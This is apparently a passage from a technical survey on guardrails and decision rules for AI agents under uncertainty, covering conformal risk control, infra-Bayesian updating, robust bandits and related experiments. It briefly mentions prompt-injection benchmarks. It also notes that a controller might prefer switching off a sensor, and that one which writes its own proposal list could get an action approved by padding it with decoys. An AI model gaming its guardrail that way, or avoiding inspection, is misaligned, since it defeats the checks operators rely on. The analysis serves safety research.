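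This limits the average, so it has the same weakness as regret. Suppose every pressure rise hurts somebody and the risk scores never reflect it. The guardrail allows 11 harms and then blocks everything. But blocked rounds count as harmless, so its strictness slowly falls and it allows another harm about once every 100 rounds, forever. The calculation also assumes that blocking an action prevents harm, which is false if an earlier action has already cracked the main.

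### Conformal methods for language-model agents

Much of the recent work treats the language model as a black box and calibrates a threshold around it. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) uses conformal risk control to balance a main objective against a guardrail measure such as the rate of safety violations. *CORA* (2026) applies the same technique to agents that operate a phone's screen. It aims to keep the rate at which the agent carries out harmful actions within a risk budget set by the user. *CORA* acknowledges that dependence between successive steps and changing conditions make such guarantees harder to obtain.

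A limit on average risk can also allow a high risk in one part of an action. When an agent sends an email, text from an untrusted web page may affect the body of the message but should never determine the recipient. If recipients make up 2% of the fields a guardrail checks, the guardrail can get half of them wrong and still meet a 1% limit on errors across all fields. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1% for recipients through the overall limit alone, engineers would have to lower that limit to 0.02%.

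*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) instead gives each type of field its own threshold and risk budget. The test used six language models and two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. Of the methods compared, this one stayed within the budget for each type of field most consistently, including when attackers adapted to it. But the formal guarantee holds only if the cases are exchangeable or engineers recalibrate the thresholds. The method also pools the rarest types of field because each has too little data, so a very rare and dangerous type could still be averaged with others.

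### Trusting a model for some predictions

Conformal methods don't require the model to be true, while a Bayesian guardrail depends entirely on the model being true. Peter Grünwald, one of the statisticians behind SafeBayes, takes a position between the two. In *Safe probability* (2017), he calls a distribution safe for a given kind of prediction if those predictions turn out, on average, as well as they would if the distribution were true. For example, a common method for sorting documents by topic wrongly assumes that the words in a text are independent of each other. It still identifies topics well, but it would be a poor way to predict the next word.

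Grünwald's main example starts from a set of distributions, called a credal set. Suppose 90% of a city's mains are sound, and each main has a blue or green tag whose connection with soundness is unknown. If the credal set allows every possible connection, the probability that a main is sound can be anywhere from 0 to 1 given either tag. Looking at the tag therefore widens the engineers' estimate from 90% to the whole range, which statisticians call dilation. Grünwald proposes ignoring the tag and continuing to use 90%.

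This is safe for any decision whose payoff depends only on whether the main is sound. If operating a sound main gains 1 and operating an unsound one loses 5, the expected gain is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, and the average over all mains will be 0.4 whatever the tags mean. But it is unsafe if the payoff also depends on the tag. If the blue tags are on the 10% of mains that are unsound, and somebody offers the engineers only blue-tagged mains, the engineers will lose 5 on every main they operate. Omega did something similar to Bob by choosing which question to ask.

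Grünwald arranges such guarantees in a hierarchy. A distribution that is correct for every prediction of interest is at the top. Calibrated forecasts, where it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, are lower down, and forecasts that are right only on average are near the bottom. Calibration alone may not be very useful. Grünwald notes that a forecaster in the Netherlands who gives a 50% chance of rain every day would be roughly calibrated.

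In an earlier draft of the paper, also called *Safe Probability*, Grünwald (2016) imagined that every statistical analysis would come with a statement of which conclusions are safe to draw from it. In the machine example, such a statement would allow engineers to use theory A to predict the status light but not harm. He conceded that his theory was still too complicated for this to become normal practice.

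The statement would also need a source of knowledge other than theory A. Grünwald's guarantees assume that the starting set of distributions contains the truth, and his paper leaves the usual kind of misspecification for later work. The set can be very wide in some respects, since the tags may mean anything, but the figure of 90% has to be right. Engineers who use a model for a safety specification therefore still need good evidence about the probability of harm, even if they can leave much of the rest of the world unmodelled.

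## Can an agent that reasons with sets still learn?

A controller that runs for years has to change its beliefs as observations come in. The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in it and keep all the results. But this can make a belief vaguer whatever the agent observes, and it can lead the agent to abandon a plan it made with the same set.

### When every observation makes a belief vaguer

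Suppose a random timer opens a relief valve in half of all hours. A neighbouring utility operates a second valve independently of the timer, and opens it with a probability *q* that may be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The controller can't see either valve, but it has a sensor that shows only whether the two are in the same position.

Before the reading, every distribution in the set gives the relief valve a probability of exactly 0.5 of being open. If the sensor shows "same", Bayes' rule gives

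0.5*q* ÷ (0.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*)) = *q*

so the probability now ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. If the sensor shows "different", the probability is 1 − *q*, which has the same range. The controller knows before it looks that its precise belief will become vague. This is dilation, the same effect as with Grünwald's coloured tags. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed it in 1993.

Dilation can make free information harmful. Suppose raising the pressure gains 1.5 if the relief valve is open and loses 1 if it is closed. Before the reading, the expected gain is 0.25 under every distribution, so a maximin controller raises the pressure. After either reading, the worst-case expected gain is 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.75, so the controller leaves the pressure alone. By its own standard, the controller would do better to disconnect the sensor beforehand, because it would then raise the pressure and keep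 the expected gain of 0.25.

The wider range isn't absurd, since the reading ties the relief valve to something the controller has little information about. Grünwald's advice to ignore such evidence would also work here, because the payoff depends only on the relief valve. But a controller that ignored every observation whose meaning was uncertain wouldn't learn much.

### An agent that abandons its own plan

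Ellsberg's urn has 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Suppose somebody draws a marble and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent receives 1. Otherwise, the agent bets on red or blue and receives 1 if the bet is correct.

Before the draw, a plan to bet on blue pays off if the marble is blue or yellow, so its worst-case chance of paying off is 2/3. A plan to bet on red pays off if the marble is red or yellow, and its worst-case chance is only 1/3. The agent therefore plans to bet on blue.

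Now the agent hears that the marble isn't yellow. If *p* was the probability of blue before the draw, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3, the probability of blue becomes *p* ÷ (1/3 + *p*). This ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of red from 1/3 to 1. Betting on red has the better worst case, 1/3 against 0, so the agent switches to red, even though its plan had already allowed for this news. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. The plan was attractive because blue and yellow hedge each other, and updating each distribution separately loses the hedge that yellow provided.

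This matters for a guardrail that approves whole plans, because the upper probability of harm it calculated no longer applies if the controller departs from the plan halfway through. The same problem weakens the defence of the maximin rule against Elga's two bets, because that defence relied on the agent foreseeing what it would later choose.

An agent could avoid the problem by choosing a complete plan at the start and following it without updating. But with only 30 yes-or-no observations, the plan would have to cover about a billion possible situations.

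### The infra-Bayesian update

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who began infra-Bayesianism, changed the update rule so that later choices agree with the original plan. In their theory, a belief is a set of pairs (*m*, *b*). The measure *m* gives every outcome a weight, like a probability distribution, except that the weights may add up to less than 1. The offset *b* is a number that stands for value from branches the agent has since ruled out.

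Each element assigns a payoff *f* the value *m*(*f*) + *b*, where *m*(*f*) is the sum of each outcome's weight times its payoff. The agent judges a choice by the lowest value any element assigns it. At the start, every *m* is an ordinary probability distribution and every *b* is 0, so this is the maximin rule.

Suppose the agent observes an event *L*, and let *g* be what its plan would have earned outside *L*. Each element then changes as follows:

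(*m*, *b*) → (*m* restricted to *L*, *b* + *m*(*g* outside *L*))

The restriction deletes the weights of outcomes outside *L*. Unlike Bayes' rule, it doesn't yet scale up the remaining weights. The value of the deleted outcomes is added to the offset.

In the urn, *L* is "not yellow" and *g* is 1:

| Probability of blue before the draw | Weight on red | Weight on blue | Offset | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on blue |
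|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Worst case | | | | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The agent bets on blue, as it planned. If a yellow marble had paid nothing, every offset would be 0 and the worst cases would be 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, so the agent would bet on red, as it would also have planned.

The method works because *m*(*f* on *L*) + *m*(*g* outside *L*) + *b* is the value of the whole plan under that element. After the observation, the agent still compares whole plans, but only those that have the same actions outside *L*.

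A last step rescales the values so that a certain payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a certain payoff of 1 is worth 1. If E is the lower expectation before the observation, then

updated value of *f* = [E(*f* on *L*, *g* outside) − E(0 on *L*, *g* outside)] ÷ [E(1 on *L*, *g* outside) − E(0 on *L*, *g* outside)]

as long as the denominator isn't zero. Rescaling doesn't change which choice is best. If the set contains only one distribution, the terms from outside *L* cancel. What remains is the expected payoff on *L* divided by the probability of *L*, which is Bayes' rule, and *g* makes no difference.

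The update also removes the harm from dilation in the valve example. Suppose the plan is to raise the pressure after either reading. Once the sensor shows "same", raising the pressure is worth 0.25 under every distribution, whereas leaving it unchanged has a worst case of −0.375. The controller still can't determine whether the relief valve is open, but reading the sensor no longer leaves it worse off.

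In return, the agent has to track what it would have earned in situations that never arose. To know *g*, it needs at least a rough plan for those situations, which brings back some of the computation that updating was meant to save. The rule is also strange as an account of belief. Two agents with the same initial set and the same observations can end up with different beliefs only because a yellow marble would have paid them different amounts.

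An agent that sticks to its plan may still have a bad plan or fail to learn. If its set allows every possible connection between past and future, no history improves the worst case, which is close to Rinard's objection to very wide sets. To learn, an agent needs several narrower sets and a way to use data to choose between them.

### Robust bandits

A robust bandit is a bandit problem in which each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every action, or "arm". The learner knows the class of hypotheses but not which one is true. In each round:

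1. The learner picks an arm.
2. An adversary picks any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to that arm.
3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from this distribution and receives the reward for it.

The adversary can use the whole history and change tactics at any time. It stands for everything the hypothesis leaves unspecified, so it needn't be a real opponent.

Let *V* be the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis, that is, the highest expected reward that any arm guarantees whatever the adversary does. Then

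regret after *T* rounds = *T* × *V* − the learner's expected total reward

Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees only that one pressure schedule earns at least 0.5 a day on average and a second earns at least 0.3, so *V* is 0.5. If the second schedule happens to earn 0.9 every day, a learner that never tries it still has no regret. This standard is easier to meet than an agnostic guarantee, which would compare the learner with the schedule that actually did best.

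Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give a reason to accept the easier standard. For some problems with many steps, any learner's regret against the best policy in hindsight grows exponentially with the number of steps. They also point out that several hypotheses can be true at once, so a learner with low regret must do nearly as well as the most favourable true one guarantees. If the class also includes the true hypothesis "the other schedule earns at least 0.8", the learner can't settle for 0.5.

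### Learning the fixed part and leaving the rest open

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced the framework with the example of a city that sets its traffic lights once a day. One road leads from a residential district to the beach and another to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The expected number of leisure trips and the expected traffic on the third road are unknown constants. But residents can divide their trips between beach and cinema however they like, even in response to the lights.

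A driver who reaches a light at a random moment waits, on average,

(red time)² ÷ (2 × (red time + green time))

With 30 seconds each of red and green, the average wait is 7.5 seconds. If drivers to the beach get 20 seconds of red and 40 of green, they wait 3.3 seconds on average, while drivers to the cinema get the reverse and wait 13.3 seconds. In the worst case everybody goes to the cinema, so the average wait is 13.3 seconds. The learner has to estimate the two constants to balance the leisure traffic against the crossing traffic, but it never has to predict how the trips divide between the beach and the cinema.

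Ordinary bandit methods don't apply to this city. Some assume that each setting of the lights has a fixed distribution of rewards. Others allow an adversary but need either a short list of settings or rewards that vary with the setting in a regular way. The rewards here may not be regular, because drivers may change their habits abruptly once a red light exceeds some length.

Kosoy's algorithm keeps the hypotheses that fit the outcomes so far. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays the best arm under that hypothesis until the outcomes are informative enough to narrow the set. So it is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what the adversary will do under that hypothesis. The learner has no regret if the arm earns what the hypothesis guarantees, and if it earns less, the outcomes will eventually show that the hypothesis is false.

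Kosoy proves that the regret over *T* rounds grows no faster than √*T*, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The bound depends on the square of the number of unknown parameters and on a measure of how close the constraints come to running along the edge of the space of outcomes, but not on the number of arms, which can be infinite. When a clear gap separates the hypotheses that recommend different arms, the regret grows only with the logarithm of *T*.

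The theorem makes four assumptions. First, each hypothesis restricts only the expected outcome. Second, these restrictions are equations. Third, the reward is a convex function of the outcome that doesn't change too steeply. Fourth, a limited number of parameters describe all the hypotheses and enter the equations linearly.

The theorem covers only hypotheses stated as equations, such as "leisure trips average 0.6". The most natural kind of safety claim is an inequality, such as "this action hurts somebody at most 1% of the time", so the theorem doesn't cover it unless engineers can restate it as an equation about some richer outcome. Kosoy reports that simple examples in which each hypothesis is an inequality on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds.

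### Which classes can an agent learn?

Appel and Kosoy study this question for hypotheses of any form. Their learner alternates between forecasting each arm's outcome and using those forecasts to choose an arm.

The forecasts come from an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against the market whenever the forecast falls outside the hypothesis's credal set. The algorithm sets the forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the forecasts kept straying from a true hypothesis, its bettor would profit reliably and end up with more money than there is. This caps the total error. With *N* hypotheses, the sum of the squared distances between the forecasts and the true hypothesis's set is at most ln(2*N* ÷ δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, however many rounds there are. For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.05, this is 10.6. (The distance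 is the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1.)

However, a forecast can stay close to the set and still be too high. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from some arm, the arm gives 0.8, and the market's forecast stays at 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis, but the learner always receives less than forecast. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a bettor who always bets that rewards will be lower than forecast.

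The choice of arms relies on an adapted version of the decision-estimation coefficient, which roughly measures how much reward a learner may have to give up when it can't distinguish the remaining hypotheses from its forecast. If this coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of the distance between forecast and hypothesis, and the forecasting errors grow more slowly than *T*, then regret grows no faster than some power of *T* below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of that distance, no algorithm can achieve such a rate.

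Appel and Kosoy improve Kosoy's bound so that it grows in proportion to the number of unknown parameters instead of its square. They also treat reinforcement learning in episodes with finitely many states and actions, where the credal sets can have any closed convex shape, including those defined by inequalities. With *H* steps in an episode, *S* states, *A* actions and *T* episodes, the regret is at most about *H*√(*S*³*AT*). The best earlier bound grew as *T*^(2/3). If we ignore constants and logarithms and put rewards on the same scale, the new bound becomes smaller after roughly *S*⁷ × *A* episodes, which is 20 million for ten states and two actions.

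Each episode starts from the same state. A main that cracked in one episode would have to be whole at the start of the next, so the result doesn't cover permanent damage. Appel and Kosoy acknowledge that their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, since it must search over mixtures of hypotheses before every choice. They leave open whether a fast algorithm could also keep the regret near √*T*.

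### From T^(2/3) to √T in polynomial time

Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which a learner runs in polynomial time, meaning its computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size and the number of rounds.

In this case the arms and the outcomes are vectors, and the set of each is a ball. The reward is linear, and a hypothesis is a list of linear equations relating the arm to the expected outcome. If we combine the number 1, the arm and the expected outcome into one vector, the equations confine that vector to a subspace, such as a plane through the origin. The learner must learn enough about this subspace.

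The learner sees noisy outcomes, so it can't be certain of any direction in the subspace. It keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that starts small and grows in the directions where it has seen outcomes. If it could see expected outcomes directly, it would add each new direction to the subspace it has found so far.

The simpler of the two algorithms works in blocks of *n* rounds and plays one arm throughout each block. If the ellipsoid contains no possible outcome for some arm, the learner plays that arm to find out more. Otherwise it plays the arm with the highest worst-case reward over the outcomes inside the ellipsoid. At the end of the block, it averages the outcomes and, if the average lies outside the ellipsoid, enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

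The ellipsoid leaves out bad outcomes that the adversary hasn't used yet, so the worst rewards computed from it are too favourable. This optimism is again deliberate. The learner may never discover the whole subspace this way, but it doesn't need to know about directions that the adversary never uses.

Two kinds of block contribute to the regret:

- A block that enlarges the ellipsoid can go badly from start to finish and cost up to about *n*. Each enlargement at least doubles a determinant that measures the ellipsoid's size, and the size can't grow without limit, so only about log *n* such blocks can occur.
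- In any other full block, the average reward falls short of *V* by at most about 1/√*n*, which is the size of the noise in an average of *n* outcomes. The block costs about √*n*, and there are at most *T* ÷ *n* of them.

The total regret is roughly *n* + *T* ÷ √*n*, which is smallest when the block length *n* is about *T*^(2/3). For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the best block length is 10,000 rounds and the regret is about 20,000.

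This learner wastes time when an arm turns out badly, because it always finishes the block. The improved algorithm removes the sharp boundary. It considers every possible outcome, but adds a penalty to the reward of an outcome according to how far it lies from the centre of the ellipsoid, measured on the ellipsoid's own scale:

score of an arm = the minimum, over all outcomes, of [reward + λ × penalty]

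The learner plays the arm with the highest score and recomputes the average outcome after every round. It ends the block and updates the ellipsoid once the number of rounds in the block times the penalty of that average reaches 1. A block may last only a few rounds if the arm's outcomes are very surprising, but it can last thousands if they are as expected. The learner now loses at most about λ + *n* ÷ λ in a block of *n* rounds, and there are only about log *T* blocks. With λ set to √*T*, the total loss is about √*T*, or roughly 1,000 for a million rounds. No learner can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, because the problem includes an older kind of bandit for which √*T* is known to be the limit.

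This also deals with an opponent who plays fair for a long time and then starts to cheat, as Omega could with Bob. The learner optimistically assumes that the fair play will continue, but a large enough departure ends the block. The ellipsoid can grow only about log *T* times, and each block adds at most about √*T* regret. This holds only if the cheating stays within what the true hypothesis allows.

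Choosing the arm takes the most computation, because the learner has to maximise a minimum. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite the minimum as a maximum, which leaves a single maximisation with a few quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. An existing algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time to any accuracy. Kosoy and Pathak disclose that GPT-6 Astra, given their notes, found the improvement from *T*^(2/3) to √*T*, and that they revised appendix proofs drafted by language models.

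### Small changes that make the problem intractable

Their special case is close to the limit of what can be learned efficiently. They prove that an efficient learner for several slightly different problems would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in the class NP, which few computer scientists think possible.

| Change to the special case | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Polynomial time, regret of about √*T* |
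| The arms form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions) | Still polynomial time, by running Exp3 on the corners |
| The outcomes form a simplex | NP-hard |
| The arms form a general polytope, such as a cube | NP-hard |
| The equations multiply arm and outcome together | NP-hard |

The hardness result for outcomes is the most troubling one for safety, because engineers would often want to describe an outcome as one item from a finite list, such as "no harm", "minor injury" and "death", and the possible distributions over such a list form a simplex. The result concerns lists that can grow without limit, so it doesn't rule out a fast method for three items.

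In the NP-hard cases in the table, even an agent that knows the true hypothesis can't efficiently find the best arm. For the simplex, Kosoy and Pathak start from the problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. They turn the network into a hypothesis whose *V* gives the largest possible number of such links. One could then solve the problem efficiently by running an efficient learner against a simulated adversary and checking which arms it ended up playing.

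Learning can be hard even when finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy. Kosoy and Pathak give an example in which both the arms and the hypotheses are groups of *k* points in a network. Each hypothesis guarantees that the points in its group are all linked to each other, and its best arm is that same group, so anyone who knows the hypothesis also knows the best arm.

The adversary now shows the learner the same network in every round. An arm's reward is the share of possible links within its group that the network contains. If some group is completely linked, its arm earns the full reward, and the learner's observations fit the corresponding hypothesis. To keep its regret low, the learner must find a completely linked group itself, which is another NP-hard problem.

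### What the learner still assumes

All these guarantees require the hypothesis class to contain a true partial description of the environment. In Appel and Kosoy's terms, some hypothesis in the class must be consistent with the environment, meaning that after every possible history and for every arm, the actual distribution of outcomes lies in the credal set that the hypothesis assigns to that arm.

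This is much weaker than requiring the true world to be in the class, because one partial description can be true of a vast number of worlds. In Appel and Kosoy's example of a household robot, fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well. A set of distributions covers the people, whose behaviour may depend on how the robot has treated them, so the class doesn't need a hypothesis that predicts what they do.

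Partial descriptions also help when two learners interact. Kosoy and Pathak explain that if Alice's strategy belongs to the class that Bob can learn against, Bob's learning strategy may have to be outside the class that Alice considers. At least one of them then lacks a grain of truth. A hypothesis that allows the other player to do anything avoids this problem, because it is true whatever the other player does.

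But a vaguer description guarantees less. In the water example, a pressure rise gains 1 and a harm loses 50. If the probability of harm is at most 0.01, each rise gains at least 0.5 on average. The description "anything may happen" is certain to be true, but it guarantees at best 0, which engineers get by leaving the pressure alone. To guarantee more than 0, they have to assume something about the pipes, and in the trapped world the assumption of at most 0.01 is false.

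The claim can also be one that nobody realized they were making. In the traffic example, residents can divide their trips as they please, but the theorem requires the expected total to stay constant, so it no longer applies if a heat wave raises the total. The true hypothesis must also give each arm the same credal set in every round. A pressure rise that cracks a main violates this condition unless the original set already included the behaviour of a cracked main.

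Sometimes the data will expose the error. Kosoy's algorithm discards hypotheses that don't fit the data, so it can run out if none of them fits, and engineers could treat that as an alarm. But if the environment matches a false description until the day the error matters, as the city's traffic might all winter, there will be no alarm before then.

Optimism can cause harm even when the hypothesis class contains a true description. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoids an action if any sufficiently plausible model predicts disaster, whereas these learners try an action if any remaining hypothesis predicts enough reward. In the trapped world, a learner that still considers the safe world possible will test that possibility by raising the pressure, and each attempt has a 20% chance of hurting somebody. Engineers could forbid every arm that is dangerous under some remaining hypothesis. But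 the learner could then no longer test the hypotheses that predict the most reward, and the proofs of low regret depend on those tests.

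## What does caution cost, and is the worst case the right standard?

A controller that judges every action by its worst case gives up reward whenever conditions are better than the worst case. Engineers can accept that loss in exchange for protection, but they need to know how much reward they lose and what they are protected against. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) measure both in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, using what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent.

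The agent's belief is a finite list of pairs, each made up of a measure and an offset, and the agent revises this list by the infra-Bayesian update. Its designers can average hypotheses with weights, as a Bayesian would, or list them separately without weights. Before each choice, the agent applies the maximin rule to a list of candidate policies. In four test problems, an agent with only one pair in its belief had exactly the same choices and regret as a Bayesian agent.

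### The trap bandit

In the main experiment, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A safe world has only these rewards, but in a risky world the better arm also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The reported regrets are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of that loss on each pull. At that rate, each pull of the better arm in a risky world loses an average of 1,000 × 0.01 − 0.4 = 9.6 compared with the other arm, while each pull of the worse arm in a safe world loses an average of 0.4.

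The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent allows for the world being risky or not without assigning a probability to either, but it gives equal prior weight to each arm being the better one. The "greedy" agents always take the action that currently looks best by their own standard.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
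|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, 99% prior on risk | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, 1% prior on risk | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, 1% prior on risk | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior finds the arm with the higher reward and keeps pulling it until the trap goes off. A trap with a 1% chance of going off on each pull has a 63% chance of going off at least once in 100 pulls, close to the 65% in the table. Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior and acts as if it were true, hardly helped, with a catastrophe rate of 64.5%.

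The infra-Bayesian agent responds to the same early rewards in the opposite way. An arm that seems to give higher rewards is more likely to be the trapped one, so the agent switches to the other. Its median regret in risky worlds is the loss from pulling the trapped arm once. In safe worlds, this behavior loses 0.4 in 99 rounds out of 100.

A greedy Bayesian also avoids the higher-reward arm if it assigns a risky world a probability above 0.4 ÷ 10 = 4%. So a Bayesian with a prior of 5%, or an uninformed prior of 50%, would have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. The experiment shows that using a set instead of a single prior protects designers who would otherwise have chosen a prior below 4% in a world where the risk is higher, but it doesn't show that sets are better in general.

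That protection adds a lot of regret if the low prior was right. When 1% of worlds are risky, the Bayesian's average regret is roughly 7 per run, even with the rare disasters included, against about 39 for the infra-Bayesian agent. If we treat the medians in the table as averages, the infra-Bayesian agent has lower average regret once more than about 6% of worlds are risky. That threshold is higher than 4% because the Bayesian stops pulling the trapped arm after the first catastrophe, which helps only if the catastrophe leaves something to protect.

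### Two arms with shifting odds

Aryal and colleagues' other bandit has no trap. Arm 1 gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism, possibly an adversary, picks new probabilities within these ranges every round. An agent following the maximin rule always pulls arm 2, because its lowest possible probability is higher (0.4 rather than 0.3). Its regret is at most 0.3 per round, compared with at most 0.5 for an agent that always pulls arm 1.

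Each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one extreme combination, such as 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. An agent certain of that combination pulls arm 1 whatever data it sees. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that other Bayesian agents are possible, and that one with a uniform prior over the ranges would pull arm 2 as well. It would expect 0.5 from arm 1 and 0.6 from arm 2. The result therefore illustrates how much a Bayesian agent's choice can depend on its prior, but an ordinary prior leads to the same choice as the worst case.

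The infra-Bayesian agent won't switch to arm 1 even if arm 1 repeatedly yields more reward. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, since an adversary might make the arm look attractive and then lower its reward. But here the refusal adds little guaranteed reward. Exp3, the standard agnostic bandit algorithm, has a regret bound of about 310 for two arms and 10,000 rounds, provided the adversary can't foresee its random choices. Since arm 2 always yields at least 0.4 on average, Exp3 guarantees an expected total of about 3,690, compared with 4,000 for always pulling arm 2. If arm 1 yields 0.7 throughout and arm 2 only 0.4, Exp3's expected total is at least 6,690, while the maximin agent's is still 4,000. A designer who gives up 0.03 of guaranteed reward per round can thus gain nearly 0.27 per round if the evidence for arm 1 proves reliable.

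An infra-Bayesian learner could do something similar if its class included narrower hypotheses, such as "arm 1 yields at least 0.6". The agent in this experiment had only the one wide set, so it had nothing to learn.

The agent also played a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 in a closed box if it predicts that the player will take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An open box always contains 1. If the predictor's accuracy is *a*, taking only the closed box earns 10*a* on average and taking both earns 11 − 10*a*, so taking one box is better when the accuracy is above 55%. The agent chose correctly at every accuracy. But it knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, and the problem involved no Knightian uncertainty. It succeeded because it evaluates whole policies, including their effect on the prediction, and a Bayesian agent programmed to do the same would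 have earned as much.

Aryal and colleagues restrict their claims to problems with finitely many outcomes, a situation that stays the same from round to round, and small sets of hypotheses. They also say that their regret bounds remain linear, meaning that the possible loss per round doesn't shrink with experience. This is partly because they define regret by comparing the agent with a player who knows the true world, while the robust-bandit theorems of Kosoy and others compare it with what the true hypothesis guarantees. By that easier standard, always pulling arm 2 has no regret.

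### When every option can do harm

In both bandits the cautious agent can fall back on a tolerable arm, but a city's water controller may not have a tolerable option. Leaving the pressure low can make hydrants too weak to fight a fire, or let dirty groundwater in through cracks. Suppose the probability that leaving it low hurts somebody is between 0.001 and 0.015, and the probability that raising it does is between 0.001 and 0.0209, as before. With a limit of 1% on the upper probability of harm, the guardrail rejects both. The city still has to do one or the other, so it will run a risk that the guardrail forbids, and the guardrail doesn't determine which.

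The maximin rule gives strange results when the set is wider still. Suppose the engineers allow the probability of harm to be anything from 0 to 1, whether or not they raise the pressure. Harm loses 50 units and raising the pressure gains 1, so the worst case is −49 if they raise it and −50 if they leave it alone. Under the maximin rule, they raise it. The worst case includes the same harm either way, so the harm cancels out of the comparison and the certain gain of 1 unit decides the choice.

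One option is to measure harm against a default, as Dalrymple's example specification does by counting only injuries that inaction would have avoided. Inaction then passes by definition, even during a fire. Engineers could instead set the guardrail to allow the option with the lowest upper probability when every option fails. In the first example, it would leave the pressure alone, at a risk of up to 1.5%, and openly break the promise of 1%. This seems better than a default that counts as safe only by definition, but it doesn't help in the second example, where both upper probabilities are 1.

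### Plans, information and coherence

Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who attributed Ellsberg's pattern to a misapplied rule of thumb, also objected to what the theories built on that pattern imply about decisions over time. An agent that judges by the worst case may abandon its own plans. Changing the update rule to prevent this makes the agent's choices depend on outcomes that can no longer happen. If the agent instead foresees that it will change its mind, it may avoid free information, like the controller with the hidden relief valve.

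Siniscalchi (2009) replied in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* that these are trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity, not defects of a particular theory of it. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, conceded that existing theories had not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational, and proposed that a reasonable agent aims for robust decisions and does not dislike ambiguity as such.

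Infra-Bayesianism accepts the oddity that looks least harmful for a guardrail, which is that ruled-out outcomes still count. An auditor then can't explain the controller's behaviour from its set and its log alone, but the other two oddities look worse. Abandoned plans undermine the guardrail's approvals, and a controller that does better by its own standard with a sensor switched off gives operators a reason not to inspect the pipes.

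### Other rules for choosing from a set

Decision theorists have proposed gentler rules than maximin that still work with a set. Minimax regret, which Savage suggested in 1951, chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Leonid Hurwicz's rule, from the same year, takes a weighted average of an action's best and worst expected values. The smooth ambiguity model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) puts a prior over the distributions in the set, but averages a function of their expected utilities that counts low values more heavily:

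value of an action = the average, over the distributions, of φ(expected utility)

The table applies each rule to the bandit with shifting odds. For smooth ambiguity, it uses a uniform prior and φ(*x*) = −exp(−0.3*x*), and converts the result back into units of reward.

| Rule | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | What somebody has to supply besides the ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0.3 | 0.4 | Nothing |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 0.5 | 0.3 | The list of alternatives |
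| Hurwicz, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.6 | The weight on the best case |
| Smooth ambiguity | 0.498 | 0.598 | A prior over the distributions, and φ |

All four select arm 2, because its range is arm 1's range moved up by 0.1. If the agent can randomise, it pulls arm 2 with probability 62.5% under minimax regret, which keeps the regret below 0.19 per round in every possible world, but still pulls arm 2 every time under maximin.

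The choice under minimax regret depends on which alternatives are available. Suppose we add a third arm that always pays when arm 1's probability is 0.7 and arm 2's is 0.4, and never pays otherwise. Its regret can reach 0.8, so the rule rejects it. But adding it raises arm 2's largest regret to 0.6 and leaves arm 1's at 0.5, so an agent that can't randomise switches from arm 2 to arm 1. A controller that writes its own list of proposals could therefore get an action approved by submitting it alongside others that are meant to lose.

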